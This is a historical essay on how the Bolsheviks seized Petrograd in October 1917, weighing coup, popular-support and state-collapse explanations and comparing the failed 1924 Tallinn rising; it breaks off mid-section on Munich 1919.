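# The Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917 as a precedent for takeover by a small group

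## How the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in October 1917

In the October Revolution, the Bolsheviks, the wing of Russian Marxism led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in Petrograd (today's St Petersburg, then the capital of Russia). It took about two days, from the morning of 24 October 1917 to the early hours of the 26th, with very little bloodshed. In February the Bolsheviks had been a marginal party of some 24,000 members, with hardly any following among the soldiers in the capital. By the end of October they held the city and had formed a government in the name of the whole country. How they did this matters to anyone who wonders whether a small group can take over a state.

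Until February 1918 Russia used a calendar thirteen days behind the Western one, so 25 October in Petrograd was 7 November in London. Dates for Russian events before the change follow the Russian calendar, known as Old Style.

### Dual power and Order No. 1

Russia had been at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1914. In February 1917 the people of Petrograd rose against Tsar Nicholas II, and the outcome depended on the garrison, the troops in and around the city. The garrison had stayed loyal in the revolution of 1905 and the monarchy had survived, but this time one unit after another joined the crowds, and the tsar fell. Historian Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* puts the garrison's strength at 215,000 to 300,000 men. Most were poorly trained wartime recruits from peasant families, and many had already served at the front and did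 not want to go back. The police had also fallen apart, so whoever governed Petrograd next would depend on these men to keep order.

Two bodies now shared authority, an arrangement historians call dual power. The Provisional Government, a cabinet that came out of the old parliament (the Duma), held office, but many workers and soldiers obeyed the Petrograd Soviet, a council of deputies elected by factories and regiments. The Soviet's leaders at first were Mensheviks, the more moderate Russian Marxists, and Socialist Revolutionaries, the party with the largest peasant following. They could have tried to form a government but chose to support the Provisional Government instead.

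The Petrograd Soviet's *Order No. I* (1917), which a crowd of soldiers drafted at the Soviet's headquarters on 1 March, set out the soldiers' side of the bargain. It required every unit to elect a committee, which would control the rifles, machine guns and armoured cars and never hand them to officers, "even at their demand". Soldiers still owed strict discipline on duty, but in politics they answered to the Soviet, and they were to obey the Duma's military commission only where its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. An officer's command now depended on the consent of a body outside the army. Two days later the Soviet made the new government promise not to disarm the troops who had joined the revolution or move them out of Petrograd.

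In April a few regiments joined street protests against the government's foreign policy. General Lavr Kornilov, who then commanded the Petrograd Military District, ordered them back to barracks. They ignored him but went back when the Soviet's Executive Committee told them to. The government could tolerate soldiers obeying the Soviet as long as the Soviet's leaders supported the government.

### How the government lost its troops

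Lenin returned from exile in April and set the party against the war and the Provisional Government, under the slogan "All power to the soviets". The party's branch for soldiers, the Military Organization, set up cells inside regiments down to company level and printed a soldiers' newspaper that soon sold 50,000 copies. According to Rabinowitch, no other major party put comparable effort into the garrison.

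On 18 June the army attacked on the Southwestern front. Its commanders believed a victory would restore discipline. In Petrograd the offensive weakened discipline instead, because it brought orders to send men and guns to the front, and the regiments with the most Bolsheviks were among the least willing to go. On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment took to the streets to force the Soviet to take power, and local Bolsheviks helped organise the revolt. The party's Central Committee, which had been trying to hold the soldiers back, took the lead late and reluctantly.

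At the height of these July Days, almost no unit would defend the government. But several guards regiments stayed in their barracks, and the movement weakened. Then word spread that loyal troops were coming from the front, and the authorities released papers purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. Neutral regiments sided with the government. Lenin went into hiding, and the police arrested many of the Military Organization's junior leaders.

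The government never completed its crackdown on the garrison and the Bolsheviks. Alexander Kerensky, who now headed it, approved a plan on 11 July to disband the most rebellious regiments and take 100,000 men out of the garrison. Commanders at the front did not want such reinforcements, and the government carried out only part of the plan. No court ever tried the Bolsheviks arrested in July. Meanwhile the offensive had collapsed and the Germans had broken through.

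Troops were just as unreliable in the countryside, where peasants were seizing land from the gentry. Victor Chernov, the minister of agriculture until August, wrote in his memoirs that soldiers sent to protect an estate in Samara province put down their rifles and joined the mowing. *The Russian Revolution*, a collection of documents edited by Robert V. Daniels, includes the passage.

In late August Kornilov, now commander-in-chief, sent troops towards Petrograd to impose military rule. Historians still dispute how far Kerensky had agreed to this beforehand. After the two men broke with each other, Kerensky had to turn to the Soviet for protection. Agitators from all the socialist parties went out and persuaded the troops to stop, while railway workers held up their trains. Stopping Kornilov this way weakened the government. It and the Soviet freed Bolshevik prisoners and allowed arms to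 go to the party's supporters in the garrison and to the Red Guards, the volunteer units of factory workers. Officers lost their remaining authority, and regiments purged them for a second time. Kerensky gained nothing from opposing Kornilov, because soldiers knew the two had been negotiating over the death penalty and curbs on soldiers' committees.

The soviets reflected the change immediately, because factories and regiments could recall their deputies and send more radical ones. The Petrograd Soviet passed a Bolshevik resolution on the question of power on 31 August, and the Moscow Soviet followed on 5 September. Later that month the Petrograd Soviet elected Leon Trotsky, just out of prison, as its chairman. The Bolsheviks, who wanted to remove the government, now controlled the Petrograd Soviet, whose consent the soldiers required before they obeyed an order.

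### The vote of 10 October

Lenin, in hiding in Finland, wrote to the Central Committee on 12 and 14 September demanding an immediate armed uprising. The committee voted to keep one copy of each letter and to prevent any move into the streets. On 29 September he offered to resign. He won the committee over only by attending an all-night meeting in Petrograd on 10 October. It voted ten to two for a resolution that placed an armed uprising "on the order of the day" but set no date.

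The two dissenters, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, explained their objections in a letter circulated within the party. They expected the Bolsheviks to win a third or more of the seats in the Constituent Assembly, the national parliament that Russia was about to elect to write a constitution, and saw no reason to risk that on an uprising. They also thought the party's support in the army was weaker than it looked. Soldiers, they argued, followed the Bolsheviks because they wanted peace, and would "pour away" if a Bolshevik government had to fight a revolutionary war. On 18 October Kamenev all but disclosed the plan in a newspaper, which gave Kerensky nearly a week's public notice of the uprising.

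Enthusiasm for an uprising was uneven among the local Bolsheviks who would have to carry it out. On 15 October nineteen district representatives reported to the party's city committee, and by Rabinowitch's count only eight of them thought the masses were ready to fight. One district had 84 rifles for its Red Guard and another had 50. Several speakers said that people would come out if the Soviet called them, but that few would do so for the party.

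The Bolshevik leaders disagreed about how to take power. Lenin wanted the uprising to come before the Second Congress of Soviets, a national meeting of deputies due on 20 October, so that the government would already have fallen when the delegates met. Trotsky and others wanted to act through the Petrograd Soviet, present each step as defensive, and have the Congress make the result legitimate. The moderate socialists postponed the Congress until the 25th, which gave both camps five more days.

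### The takeover of the garrison

Kerensky gave the Bolsheviks a pretext on 5 October when, with the Germans advancing along the Baltic coast, he told Colonel Polkovnikov, the commander of the Petrograd Military District, to prepare the garrison's regiments for the front. The soldiers concluded that he wanted to rid the capital of revolutionary troops, and Rabinowitch thinks they were largely right. Regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now declared their support for the Soviet. Cossack units, which the government had counted on, joined them or announced that they were neutral.

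The committee that the Bolsheviks used to seize power began as a Menshevik proposal. Hoping to get the soldiers to accept the transfer, the Mensheviks suggested that the Soviet form a committee on the defence of the city. To general surprise, the Bolsheviks agreed, and on 16 October the Soviet approved what became the Military Revolutionary Committee. A Menshevik speaker protested that it was a headquarters for seizing power. Trotsky did not deny that the party intended to seize power, and turned the debate back to whether the troops should go. The Mensheviks refused to take their seats, which left the committee to the Bolsheviks and their allies, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a faction breaking away from the Socialist Revolutionary Party. Pavel Lazimir, a young military clerk from this faction, became chairman, which helped to keep up the appearance that the committee belonged to the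 Soviet rather than to a party.

The committee began work on 20 October, the day the Congress was originally due to open. It sent commissars to the regiments and arms depots. Many of these commissars were Bolshevik soldiers and young officers whom the government had jailed in July. At the arsenal beside the Peter and Paul Fortress, across the river from the Winter Palace, the workers asked for control over the issue of weapons. The commissar sent there stopped a shipment of 10,000 rifles to the Don region.

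On the night of 21 October a delegation from the committee told Polkovnikov that his orders would need its signature. He refused, and said that the garrison was in his hands. The next day the committee told the troops that any order without its signature was invalid. Polkovnikov called a meeting of garrison representatives for one o'clock, but the committee held its own meeting first, at eleven. The government had earlier tried to have delegates from the front shame the garrison into moving there, and that had also failed.

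Very few people had to act for this step to succeed. The commissars had to turn up, and the regimental committees had to accept them. The rank and file only had to stay in barracks and keep ignoring headquarters, as most of them had done on and off since April. Trotsky later reckoned that this step had settled at least three-quarters of the outcome.

### 24 October

The government acted first, at about half past five in the morning, when a detachment of officer cadets arrived at the plant that printed the Bolshevik newspapers. According to *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R*, the official Soviet account, a militia commissar led them and carried an order from the chief of the military district to close the papers. The cadets sealed the plant, but within hours the Military Revolutionary Committee sent soldiers to reopen it and called on every unit to stand ready against a counter-revolution.

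The minutes of the Bolshevik Central Committee that morning record surprisingly modest preparations for the eve of a seizure of power. Members arranged a guard for the printing plant, assigned individuals to maintain contact with the railways and the post and telegraph, and chose the Peter and Paul Fortress as a reserve headquarters in case they lost the Smolny Institute, the former girls' school where the Soviet met. Daniels reads the minutes as evidence that the Bolsheviks had little plan beyond fending off the government.

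Kerensky responded by calling for cadets and shock troops from outside the city, but the Military Revolutionary Committee announced that those at Oranienbaum and Tsarskoe Selo had refused to move. The government ordered the cruiser *Aurora* to leave the city, but its sailors asked the committee what to do, and stayed. In the afternoon Polkovnikov sent cadets to raise the bridges that linked the centre with the workers' districts. Scuffles followed, and by night soldiers and Red Guards held the Liteiny Bridge, one of those he had wanted raised.

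Kerensky also went to ask for the backing of the Pre-Parliament, an advisory council that was to sit until the Constituent Assembly met. It voted 123 to 102, with 26 abstentions, for a resolution that condemned the coming uprising but blamed the government's delays over land and peace, and called for a new committee of public safety to deal with the unrest. In his history of the revolution, Trotsky recounts with relish that Kerensky threatened to resign and that the moderate leaders hurried to the palace to explain that they had meant the resolution only in theory.

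By then the Bolsheviks had taken the telegraph office. Stanislav Pestkovsky, one of the men sent to take it, recalled that neither he nor his companion had a revolver, and that they found no Bolsheviks among the three thousand employees. But the soldiers on guard, from the Kexholm Regiment, accepted the committee's written order. Project 1917, a day-by-day chronicle of the year, puts the takeover at ten past five. At eight, cadets came to relieve the guard, but the Kexholm soldiers declined to leave and the cadets went away.

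Even those involved were unsure whether this was yet an insurrection. Trotsky told the Petrograd Soviet that evening that the committee existed to defend the revolution and that the Congress would settle the question of power. He later said that he had been concealing his intentions, but Daniels suspects that he meant it at the time and changed his account afterwards. Lenin, still in hiding, wrote that the party must arrest the government that night. He then set off for Smolny by tram and on foot, arriving between half past ten and midnight.

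### 25 October and the Congress of Soviets

In the early hours the committee's forces moved on the places they did not yet hold. At the telephone exchange, a company of the Kexholm Regiment ran in past an armoured car and found cadets coming out of the guardroom with their rifles. Someone shouted at the cadets to unload, and they obeyed. The commissar, Mikhail Lashevich, and the company's commander, Alexei Zakharov, each later claimed to have given the order, but they agreed that nobody fired. The soldiers guarding the State Bank said they already supported the committee and took offence at the idea of being relieved. The committee's forces took railway stations, the treasury and the post office in the same way. By eight in the morning Lashevich had carried out all his orders.

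The commanders at the government's headquarters had done very little during the night. Pyotr Palchinsky, an official who went there at half past eleven to find out what they intended, noted the "absence of any plan whatever". According to *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, by the morning of the 25th the government held only the district headquarters and the Winter Palace, where the cabinet met. Kerensky left by car to look for loyal troops outside the city. At ten the Military Revolutionary Committee proclaimed that the Provisional Government had fallen, about sixteen hours before its ministers were arrested. Soldiers also closed the Pre-Parliament.

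People who were there describe the capture of the Winter Palace as closer to a muddle than to the great assault shown in later Soviet films. Palchinsky, whom the ministers put in joint charge of the defence that afternoon, had no plan of the building and no food for its garrison of cadets, Cossacks and a women's battalion. The artillery cadets left in the early evening with most of their guns, and the Cossacks followed. Across the river, Georgy Blagonravov, the Bolshevik commissar of the Peter and Paul Fortress, found that his field guns were rusty and that his gunners preferred to stay neutral. His men searched a long time for a lantern to use as the signal, then struggled to hang it on the flagpole where the other units could see it. Trams kept running over the bridge nearby. The *Aurora* fired a blank at about a quarter to ten. When two sailors finally got the fortress guns to work, they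 fired thirty or more rounds and hit the palace twice.

Meanwhile, small groups of soldiers kept getting in through unguarded doors. Palchinsky disarmed about fifty of them without a struggle, but more came, and the defenders decided not to shoot. At about two in the morning on 26 October, Vladimir Antonov-Ovseyenko, one of the committee's leaders, arrested the ministers and had them marched to the fortress.

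The Second Congress of Soviets opened at Smolny late on the evening of the 25th, during the siege. Bolsheviks and Left Socialist Revolutionaries together had a majority of the delegates. The Mensheviks and the other Socialist Revolutionaries denounced the seizure as illegal and walked out. They had no troops, so their protest could not save the cabinet, but their departure removed most of the people who would have argued for a coalition of all the socialist parties. Daniels argues that this break, which the fighting had provoked, freed Lenin to form a government of Bolsheviks alone, and Rabinowitch finds the argument persuasive.

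The delegates who stayed endorsed a proclamation, drafted by Lenin, that took power in the name of the soviets and promised peace, land to the peasants and bread to the cities. It also called on railwaymen to stop any troop trains that Kerensky sent against Petrograd. On 26 October the delegates approved decrees on peace and land and voted in a cabinet, the Council of People's Commissars, headed by Lenin. The cabinet was formally another provisional government, with a mandate only until the Constituent Assembly met.

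## Why it succeeded: conspiracy, popular support or state collapse

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd quickly and almost without bloodshed. This could have happened because a few determined people carried out a coup, because most of the city's workers and soldiers wanted a change of government, or because nobody would defend the existing cabinet. Historians have argued for all three explanations, and few rely on only one.

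### A determined minority

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, made the best-known case that the October seizure of power was a coup. In *The Russian Revolution* (1990) he called it "the capture of governmental power by a small minority" (quoted in the publisher's description, Penguin Random House 1991). *Publishers Weekly*'s review of his shorter account, *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution*, summarizes his argument that a tight conspiracy put on a show of mass participation but seized power with almost no mass involvement. Much of what happened on 24 and 25 October fits this account. No great crowds marched on the government, and the Bolsheviks acted through a committee that nominally belonged to the Soviet.

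Pipes thought a conspiratorial minority could seize power partly because Russia's rulers had already weakened the state. According to *Publishers Weekly*'s review of *The Russian Revolution*, he blamed Kerensky's rash actions and the dissolution of the police and the provincial bureaucracy, which plunged the country into anarchy.

His claims about secrecy are harder to accept. Geoffrey Swain, in *The Centenary of the Russian Revolution* (2017), quotes him as writing that the coup was "so surreptitious" that Lenin refused to have his plans written down. Yet Kamenev had all but announced the uprising in a newspaper, and Lenin had put a good deal in writing.

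One of Lenin's September letters to the Central Committee, *Marxism and Insurrection*, answers the charge of Blanquism, the belief (named after the French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui) that a small band of conspirators can seize power on the people's behalf. Lenin set three conditions for an uprising. It had to rest on the advanced class, meaning the workers, and not on a conspiracy or a party. It needed a revolutionary upsurge among the people. And it had to come when the most active revolutionaries were at their boldest and their enemies and half-hearted friends were wavering most. He argued that these conditions had been missing in July, because the party had no majority among the workers and soldiers of Petrograd and Moscow, and the army and the provinces would have marched against the capital. By mid-September he thought all three were in place.

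Lenin argued that only then did insurrection become "an art" with practical rules. He told the party to organise a headquarters, occupy the Peter and Paul Fortress, arrest the government and the General Staff, and take the telegraph and the telephone exchange. His "Advice of an Onlooker", written on 8 October, names the telephone exchange, the telegraph office, the railway stations and "above all, the bridges" as the places to seize and hold whatever the losses. He wanted small detachments of the most determined workers and sailors to take them. But he also asked for "a gigantic superiority of forces" over the 15,000 to 20,000 cadets and Cossacks he expected to fight for the government. The fleet and troops were to converge on the city from Finland, Reval (now Tallinn) and Kronstadt.

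The Military Revolutionary Committee took most of the places on Lenin's list but did not follow his plan of attack. Most of the city changed hands before outside reinforcements arrived, with little of the "two or three days' fighting" on which he thought success depended. Lenin had also copied out a rule from Marx that the defensive is the death of every armed rising, but the committee presented nearly every step as defence.

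In *The Technique of the Coup d'État* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte kept Lenin's list of targets but dropped his conditions for an insurrection. Malaparte credited the victory to Trotsky and about a thousand picked workers, soldiers and sailors. For ten days, he wrote, groups of three or four wandered unarmed through the telephone exchange, the post office and the railway stations, learning the layout of each building. Squads then rehearsed capturing them, and the squad for one station had 25 Latvian soldiers, two sailors and ten railwaymen. Kerensky had guarded the ministries and palaces, as any government of the time would have done. In Malaparte's account, Trotsky understood that a modern state depends on its power stations, telegraphs, railways and water mains, and that whoever held those could deal with the ministers later. Malaparte thought the method would have worked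 just as well against Lloyd George in Britain or Poincaré in France.

Trotsky replied to Malaparte in a 1932 lecture in Copenhagen, *In Defence of October*. He said the conversations Malaparte attributed to him and Lenin were entirely invented, and he asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough. He compared a revolutionary party to, at most, an obstetrician performing a Caesarean, and said Russia was already carrying the revolution.

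Trotsky had good reason to present himself as the leader of a great social movement rather than the organiser of a clever coup, but the evidence supports him. In Malaparte's version, sailors throw hand grenades out of the telegraph office to scatter its defenders, whereas Pestkovsky, who was there, needed only a written order. Malaparte also contradicts himself, with Lenin receiving a report at Smolny at six in the evening on the 24th but leaving his hiding place for Smolny the next day. More damagingly, even Malaparte's Trotsky needs more than technique. He says that the chaos in a city full of deserters is worth more to him than a general strike, and that he could not attack the government until he was sure the garrison would not come to its rescue. A thousand men might be enough to take a capital if its garrison of more than 200,000 stands aside, but Malaparte never explains how to get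 a garrison to do that.

### A party that followed its supporters

Soviet historians and Western writers who saw October as a coup disagreed about whether the masses supported the Bolsheviks, but both described the party as a disciplined organisation under Lenin's direction, as Rabinowitch points out in *How the Bolsheviks Won* (*Jacobin*, 2017). Rabinowitch expected to find the same. His first book had shown a loose, divided party stumbling into the July Days, and he supposed that it must have become more disciplined afterwards to win in October.

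In a preface published by the University of Pittsburgh Press (2026), Rabinowitch recalls his surprise at finding that the Bolshevik party still tolerated deep disagreement, that its local branches still defended their independence, and that its leaders kept adjusting to the mood in the factories and barracks. He came to think that these habits were among the main reasons for its success, along with its programme of immediate peace, land and bread, and a government of the socialist parties in the soviets until the Constituent Assembly met.

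Other historians have explained why that programme appealed to people. In *Red Petrograd* (1983), Steve Smith found that workers in the city's factories set up committees to keep their plants open and their jobs safe, and turned to more radical politics as the economy failed. Rex Wade, a historian of the Red Guards, gives the central role to popular demand for soviet power. He argues that Kerensky's raid on the Bolshevik press, more than any order from Lenin, set off the seizure.

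In *The New York Review of Books* in 1977, a reviewer of Rabinowitch's *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* admired the research but questioned whether anyone had ever believed the opposite of its conclusions. The reviewer wrote that most serious historians already accepted that the Bolsheviks had substantial support in Petrograd, or at least "benevolent neutrality". These historians had not thought the party disciplined either, and the reviewer argued that it could hardly have been after growing from about 24,000 members in January 1917 to about 240,000 by August.

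This was a fair complaint in 1977, though Pipes's later books revived the picture of a tight conspiracy. The reviewer mainly disagreed with Rabinowitch about what the support meant. Workers and soldiers backed the Bolsheviks because they believed they would get a government of the soviets, and the reviewer thought the coup was disguised well enough to deceive them. Rabinowitch accepted that the party had received German money but did not think it very important. The reviewer gave it more weight, citing evidence that it paid for intensive propaganda in the army.

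"Benevolent neutrality" differs from support. Rabinowitch's evidence shows convincingly that the garrison would not fight for Kerensky, but it does not show that many soldiers would have fought for the Bolsheviks. The party's own district representatives doubted in mid-October that many would, though few soldiers ended up having to fight.

### A government without defenders

Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, attributes October mainly to events in the villages. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *How Stalin Became the Most Powerful Dictator in History*, he argues that governments elsewhere in Europe could put down revolts in their cities because they had armies of peasants who owned some land and wanted order. Russia's peasants had not got enough land when serfdom ended in the 1860s, and in 1917 they were taking it. The same peasants made up the army that would have had to put down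 a revolution. Kotkin accepts Patel's summary that some kind of leftist revolution was inevitable in 1917 but a Bolshevik one was not, and he attributes the inevitability to land hunger.

Trotsky, who shared none of Kotkin's politics, said much the same in Copenhagen. By his figures, peasant revolts had reached 482 of old Russia's 642 districts, about three-quarters, by the autumn. He said the workers could not have come to power in 1917 if the propertied classes had dealt with the land question in time.

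Kotkin adds that liberals who overthrew an old regime in an age of mass politics usually soon lost control to more radical, leftist movements, and he lists Mexico, Iran, China and Portugal along with Russia. The list shows how fragile such governments were, but their successors did not always come from the left. In Portugal, right-wing officers ended the republic in 1926.

*All Power to the Soviets*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, quotes Alexei Peshekhonov, a former minister of food supply in the Provisional Government, who recalled that the new government was never a real state authority, only "the symbol" of one. Courts and police had vanished in February, and what order remained held by inertia. "The forces needed to support it with compulsion," he recalled, "were simply not there." The essay also cites Vladimir Stankevich, an assistant to Kerensky, who reported that soldiers were robbing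 the population and the military police often joined in. Both men had served the defeated side, and it suited them to blame circumstances. But their accounts agree with what the government's commanders found on 24 October, when hardly anyone they called on came.

This explanation accounts poorly for the timing. Peasants had wanted more land for decades and the police had disappeared in February, yet in July the government survived an armed revolt in the capital. Lenin thought that the army would have marched on Petrograd if the Bolsheviks had taken power that summer, and that the Kornilov affair had changed this. So the government still had some force to call on in July and had lost most of it by October, partly because of what its own leaders did in between.

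Robert Daniels argued in *Red October* (1967) that the Bolsheviks won against all reasonable odds, through a run of accidents and of mistakes by their opponents. These included the Mensheviks' proposal for a defence committee, the five-day delay of the Congress and Kerensky's raid on the printing plant. Daniels is persuasive that the margin was narrow on particular days, but many of these events mattered only because the soldiers no longer obeyed the government. If the garrison had been loyal, Kerensky's badly planned raid would have been a minor embarrassment.

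### How small was the group?

How far conspiracy explains the Bolsheviks' success depends on whom one counts. Twelve of the Central Committee's twenty-one full members attended the meeting of 10 October, and ten of them voted for an uprising. That is a tiny group, but its vote did not itself move any troops.

The number who took an active part in the seizure is much less certain. Malaparte's figure of a thousand comes from an account full of invented scenes. George Walford, in *Not Even by Force*, says a few thousand at most. Trotsky later estimated at most 25,000 to 30,000, and he had reason to prefer a large number. Even his figure is only about a tenth the size of the garrison.

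The party had grown again since August, to 350,000 members by October according to official Soviet histories. Most had joined within the past few months, and few knew anything of the Central Committee's plans. They mattered because nearly every large factory and regiment had Bolsheviks who could win votes and vouch for the committee's commissars.

Then there were the party's voters. In mid-November, with the Bolsheviks already in office, Russians began voting for the Constituent Assembly. In the historian Oliver Radkey's reconstruction of the returns, the Bolsheviks won just under ten million votes out of more than forty million:

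| Where | Bolshevik share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Whole country | about 24% |
| Petrograd (city) | about 45% |
| Moscow (city) | about 48% |
| Northern front | about 56% |
| Western front | about 67% |

The Socialist Revolutionaries came first nationally with about two-fifths of the vote, and they also beat the Bolsheviks on the more distant Southwestern and Romanian fronts. The Bolsheviks won less than a third of the seats, the minimum Zinoviev and Kamenev had expected.

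These results do not support Lenin's claim in September that the majority of the people were following the party. They fit a narrower claim in another of his letters, *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power* (12 September), that the "active majority of revolutionary elements in the two chief cities" was enough to carry the rest of the country. The party won only a minority of the national vote. It was strongest in the capital, in Moscow and among the armies that Kerensky would most naturally have called on for help, and it came close to a majority in these places, which decided who governed the country. Pipes is right that a small number of people carried out the seizure, but they could do so safely because millions of others had already turned against the government.

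### Soviet power and Bolshevik power

Most people who wanted soviet power in October do not seem to have wanted one party to rule alone. Of some 670 delegates to the Second Congress of Soviets, about 300 were Bolsheviks, but about 505 arrived committed to transferring power to the soviets. Before the walkout, the delegates, including the Bolsheviks, voted unanimously for a motion by the Menshevik Julius Martov to seek a government of all the socialist parties.

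Lenin never meant the slogan "All power to the soviets" unconditionally. Peter Hallward, in *Lenin and the Demands of 1917* (2024), quotes him writing in April that the party would favour giving power to the soviets only once they "adopt our policy". When the Petrograd Soviet sided with the moderates in July, Lenin argued that the time for the slogan had passed, and a party congress dropped it. Activists in closer touch with their members soon persuaded him to bring it back. In Hallward's reading, Lenin cared about expressing the people's will and would accept whichever body did so. That gave a great deal of power to whoever judged what the people wanted, which in practice was the party.

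Swain concludes that October was both a social revolution and a coup. Workers taking over factories and peasants seizing land brought down the Provisional Government. The coup, in his view, was aimed at the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who were strong in the peasant soviets and had a good claim to share in any soviet government. It ensured that the Bolsheviks alone would benefit from the revolution. Treating October as both explains how the Bolsheviks' allies could help them win and then end up outside the first cabinet, which neither label can explain alone.

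In the election, a large majority of voters chose parties other than the Bolsheviks. The results do not show how many peasants preferred the Left Socialist Revolutionaries. In most places the Socialist Revolutionary Party had drawn up a single list of candidates before it split, so a vote for that list could have been meant for either wing.

### Was Lenin indispensable?

Lenin had to push the party toward insurrection. At the meeting of 10 October, according to the Central Committee's minutes, he complained of "a sort of indifference to the question of insurrection" since the beginning of September. Five days later even the Military Organization, whose members had helped start the July revolt, was holding back. Tony Cliff, in *Lenin Calls Up the Insurrection*, quotes its representative, Nevsky, telling Petrograd's Bolsheviks that it had "suddenly begun to move to the right". Without Lenin's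 letters and his threat to resign, the party might well have waited for the Congress of Soviets or the Constituent Assembly. In a 1935 diary entry, Trotsky doubted that he could have overcome the Bolshevik leaders' resistance without Lenin.

Lenin's judgement of timing was much worse. According to Trotsky's *History of the Russian Revolution*, Lenin spent 111 days in hiding, from 6 July to 25 October, largely cut off from the party's organisations and the city's workers. Rabinowitch thinks the colleagues who ignored Lenin's September letters understood better than he did how limited the party's support was, and how attached Petrograd's workers and soldiers were to a government of several socialist parties. The reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* gave Lenin the decisive role in planning the rising, but agreed that it could have failed if carried out his way, as a military coup unconnected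 with the Congress.

On the evening of 24 October, Lenin was still writing to the Central Committee to urge it to act at once. Some historians treat this letter, *Lenin Urges the Immediate Seizure of Power*, as proof that he directed the uprising, while others read it as an attempt to force a decision while he was in hiding. The second reading fits the timetable better, since the Military Revolutionary Committee had already taken the telegraph office that afternoon. Lenin's arrival at Smolny probably made the committee bolder overnight, but he did not start the operation.

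Lenin had more influence on the kind of government that followed than on whether Kerensky fell. By the time the Congress of Soviets met, Kerensky had almost no troops in Petrograd and most delegates wanted soviet power, so the soviets could plausibly have replaced him even if Lenin had stayed in Finland. They would probably have tried to form a coalition, which might not have lasted because the Mensheviks and the right wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries opposed soviet government on principle. But the Bolsheviks would have found it much harder to take office alone if the Congress had voted Kerensky out before anyone surrounded the Winter Palace.

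## Attempts to repeat October, and what it took to keep power

The best-known Communist attempts to seize power outside Russia all failed, most within days. The Communists who made them knew how October had gone, and Moscow gave them money, weapons and instructors, mostly through the Communist International (Comintern), which it founded in 1919 to spread revolution. Their failures count against Malaparte's claim that about a thousand trained men could take any modern capital.

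The most informative failure was in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, because the Bolsheviks had already taken power there once. In October 1917, when Estonia still belonged to Russia, a local Military Revolutionary Committee took over the city. Jaan Anvelt led the Bolshevik government there until the Germans approached in February 1918. In 1924 he led a second attempt to seize the city, but it failed within a morning.

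### Tallinn, 1 December 1924

Anvelt's party had some grounds for confidence. The historian Toomas Hiio, in *The Communist coup attempt in Estonia on 1 December 1924*, describes a country in a slump, where lists under Communist control had won a third of the vote in Tallinn's council elections the year before. But early in 1924 the government had arrested many of the party's best organisers. In August the party asked Moscow for arms and for Estonians serving in the Red Army. Moscow set up a commission to supervise the rising, and its members probably included Kamenev, who had voted against the uprising of 1917. In November the commission warned the Estonians not to start unprepared. An order to stop went out on 29 November, but it came too late to prevent the rising.

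The plan closely resembled the one used in Petrograd, as the investigative outlet The Insider notes, with the railway station, the main post office and the government offices among the first targets. The party relied entirely on surprise. *Armed Insurrection* (Neuberg, 1928), a Comintern manual for insurgents, says the party decided not to call a strike first because a strike would have warned the government. Several people wrote the manual under the pseudonym "Neuberg", reportedly including the Red Army commander Mikhail Tukhachevsky and Ho Chi Minh.

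To keep the plan secret, the organisers told their squads only that they should come to an illegal meeting on a Sunday night and bring any weapons they had. Of the 400 men on the lists, 227 came. By Hiio's figures, more than half of the squads' members had no military experience, and the squads had about 100 pistols, 60 rifles and carbines, and three sub-machine guns. The organisers expected about 800 cadets, trainee sergeants, headquarters troops and police to fight for the government, and hoped that the rest of the garrison would stay passive or join them.

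The attack began at about 5:15 in the morning. At the military school, one group surprised the cadets asleep on the ground floor, but those upstairs reached their rifles and drove the attackers out. At the mounted police barracks, a bomb failed to explode, and scouts had mistaken the building where most of the men slept for a bath-house. A Communist soldier drove a tank out of its hangar, but a sergeant-major killed him. Forty men from the signals battalion across the road were supposed to join in but never came, apparently because the man who had promised them was working for Estonian military intelligence.

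The squads did take the central station, the main post office, the government building and the residence of the head of government, Friedrich Akel, who hid in the attic. Lenin had told his party to seize these kinds of places in 1917, but holding them made almost no difference. General Ernst Põdder, who commanded a division in another town and happened to be in Tallinn, retook the post office with an armoured car shortly after a quarter to seven. Trainee sergeants recaptured the station at about a quarter past eight. The rebels lasted longest at an airfield outside the centre, which they held for over five hours, according to *‘That was a stunned herd…’ The Lasnamäe aerodrome* (2024), an article in an Estonian history journal.

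The government did not need most of the garrison to fight for it. The rebels sent nine men to win over an infantry battalion. Neuberg points out that its soldiers woke in the dark to a few strangers announcing a revolution, with nobody in the streets to confirm it. The battalion stayed neutral. Neutrality had helped the Bolsheviks in Petrograd because other regiments obeyed the Military Revolutionary Committee and far outnumbered Kerensky's cadets. In Tallinn the rebels had no regiments, so a few hundred cadets, trainee sergeants and police could beat them.

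Accounts differ on what happened at the airfield. Neuberg writes that the airmen declared unanimously for the revolution. According to Hiio, the rebels gave the airmen back their weapons to fight off government troops, and the airmen killed the rebels' commander. If Hiio is right, the airmen had gone along with the rebels because the rebels held the guns.

Estonian soldiers also had less reason than Russian ones to abandon their officers. They had no war to escape, and more Estonian peasants had a stake in preserving order because the state had broken up the great estates in 1919 and given some of the land to men who fought for independence. Kotkin thinks Russia's peasant soldiers lacked such a stake. Hiio adds that Estonians of nearly all political views had served together in the war of independence, and that most officers and sergeants had recent combat experience.

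Neuberg blames the defeat mainly on the party's isolation from the workers, who watched without joining in. The Comintern had a motive to favor this explanation, since it protected the doctrine that an insurrection needs the masses. But Hiio, who has no such motive, also found the workers indifferent or even hostile. The fighting killed 12 attackers and 21 people on the government's side, including a minister. Military tribunals in the city then executed 97 more people.

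### Budapest, Munich, Hamburg and Canton

In Hungary the Communists gained power without an uprising. In March 1919 the government resigned rather than accept an Allied demand to give up more territory. The Social Democrats did not want to govern alone and made a deal with Béla Kun, the Communist leader, who was in prison. Kun had joined the Bolsheviks as a prisoner of war in Russia, but he did not copy Lenin's land decree. He turned the great estates into state farms instead of dividing them, and so lost the peasants' support.

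Anarchists and independent socialists proclaimed a soviet republic in Munich in April 1919, and the Communists took it over six days later. The Communists armed the workers, but Germany's national government still had troops and right-wing volunteer units, the Freikorps, willing to march on the city.

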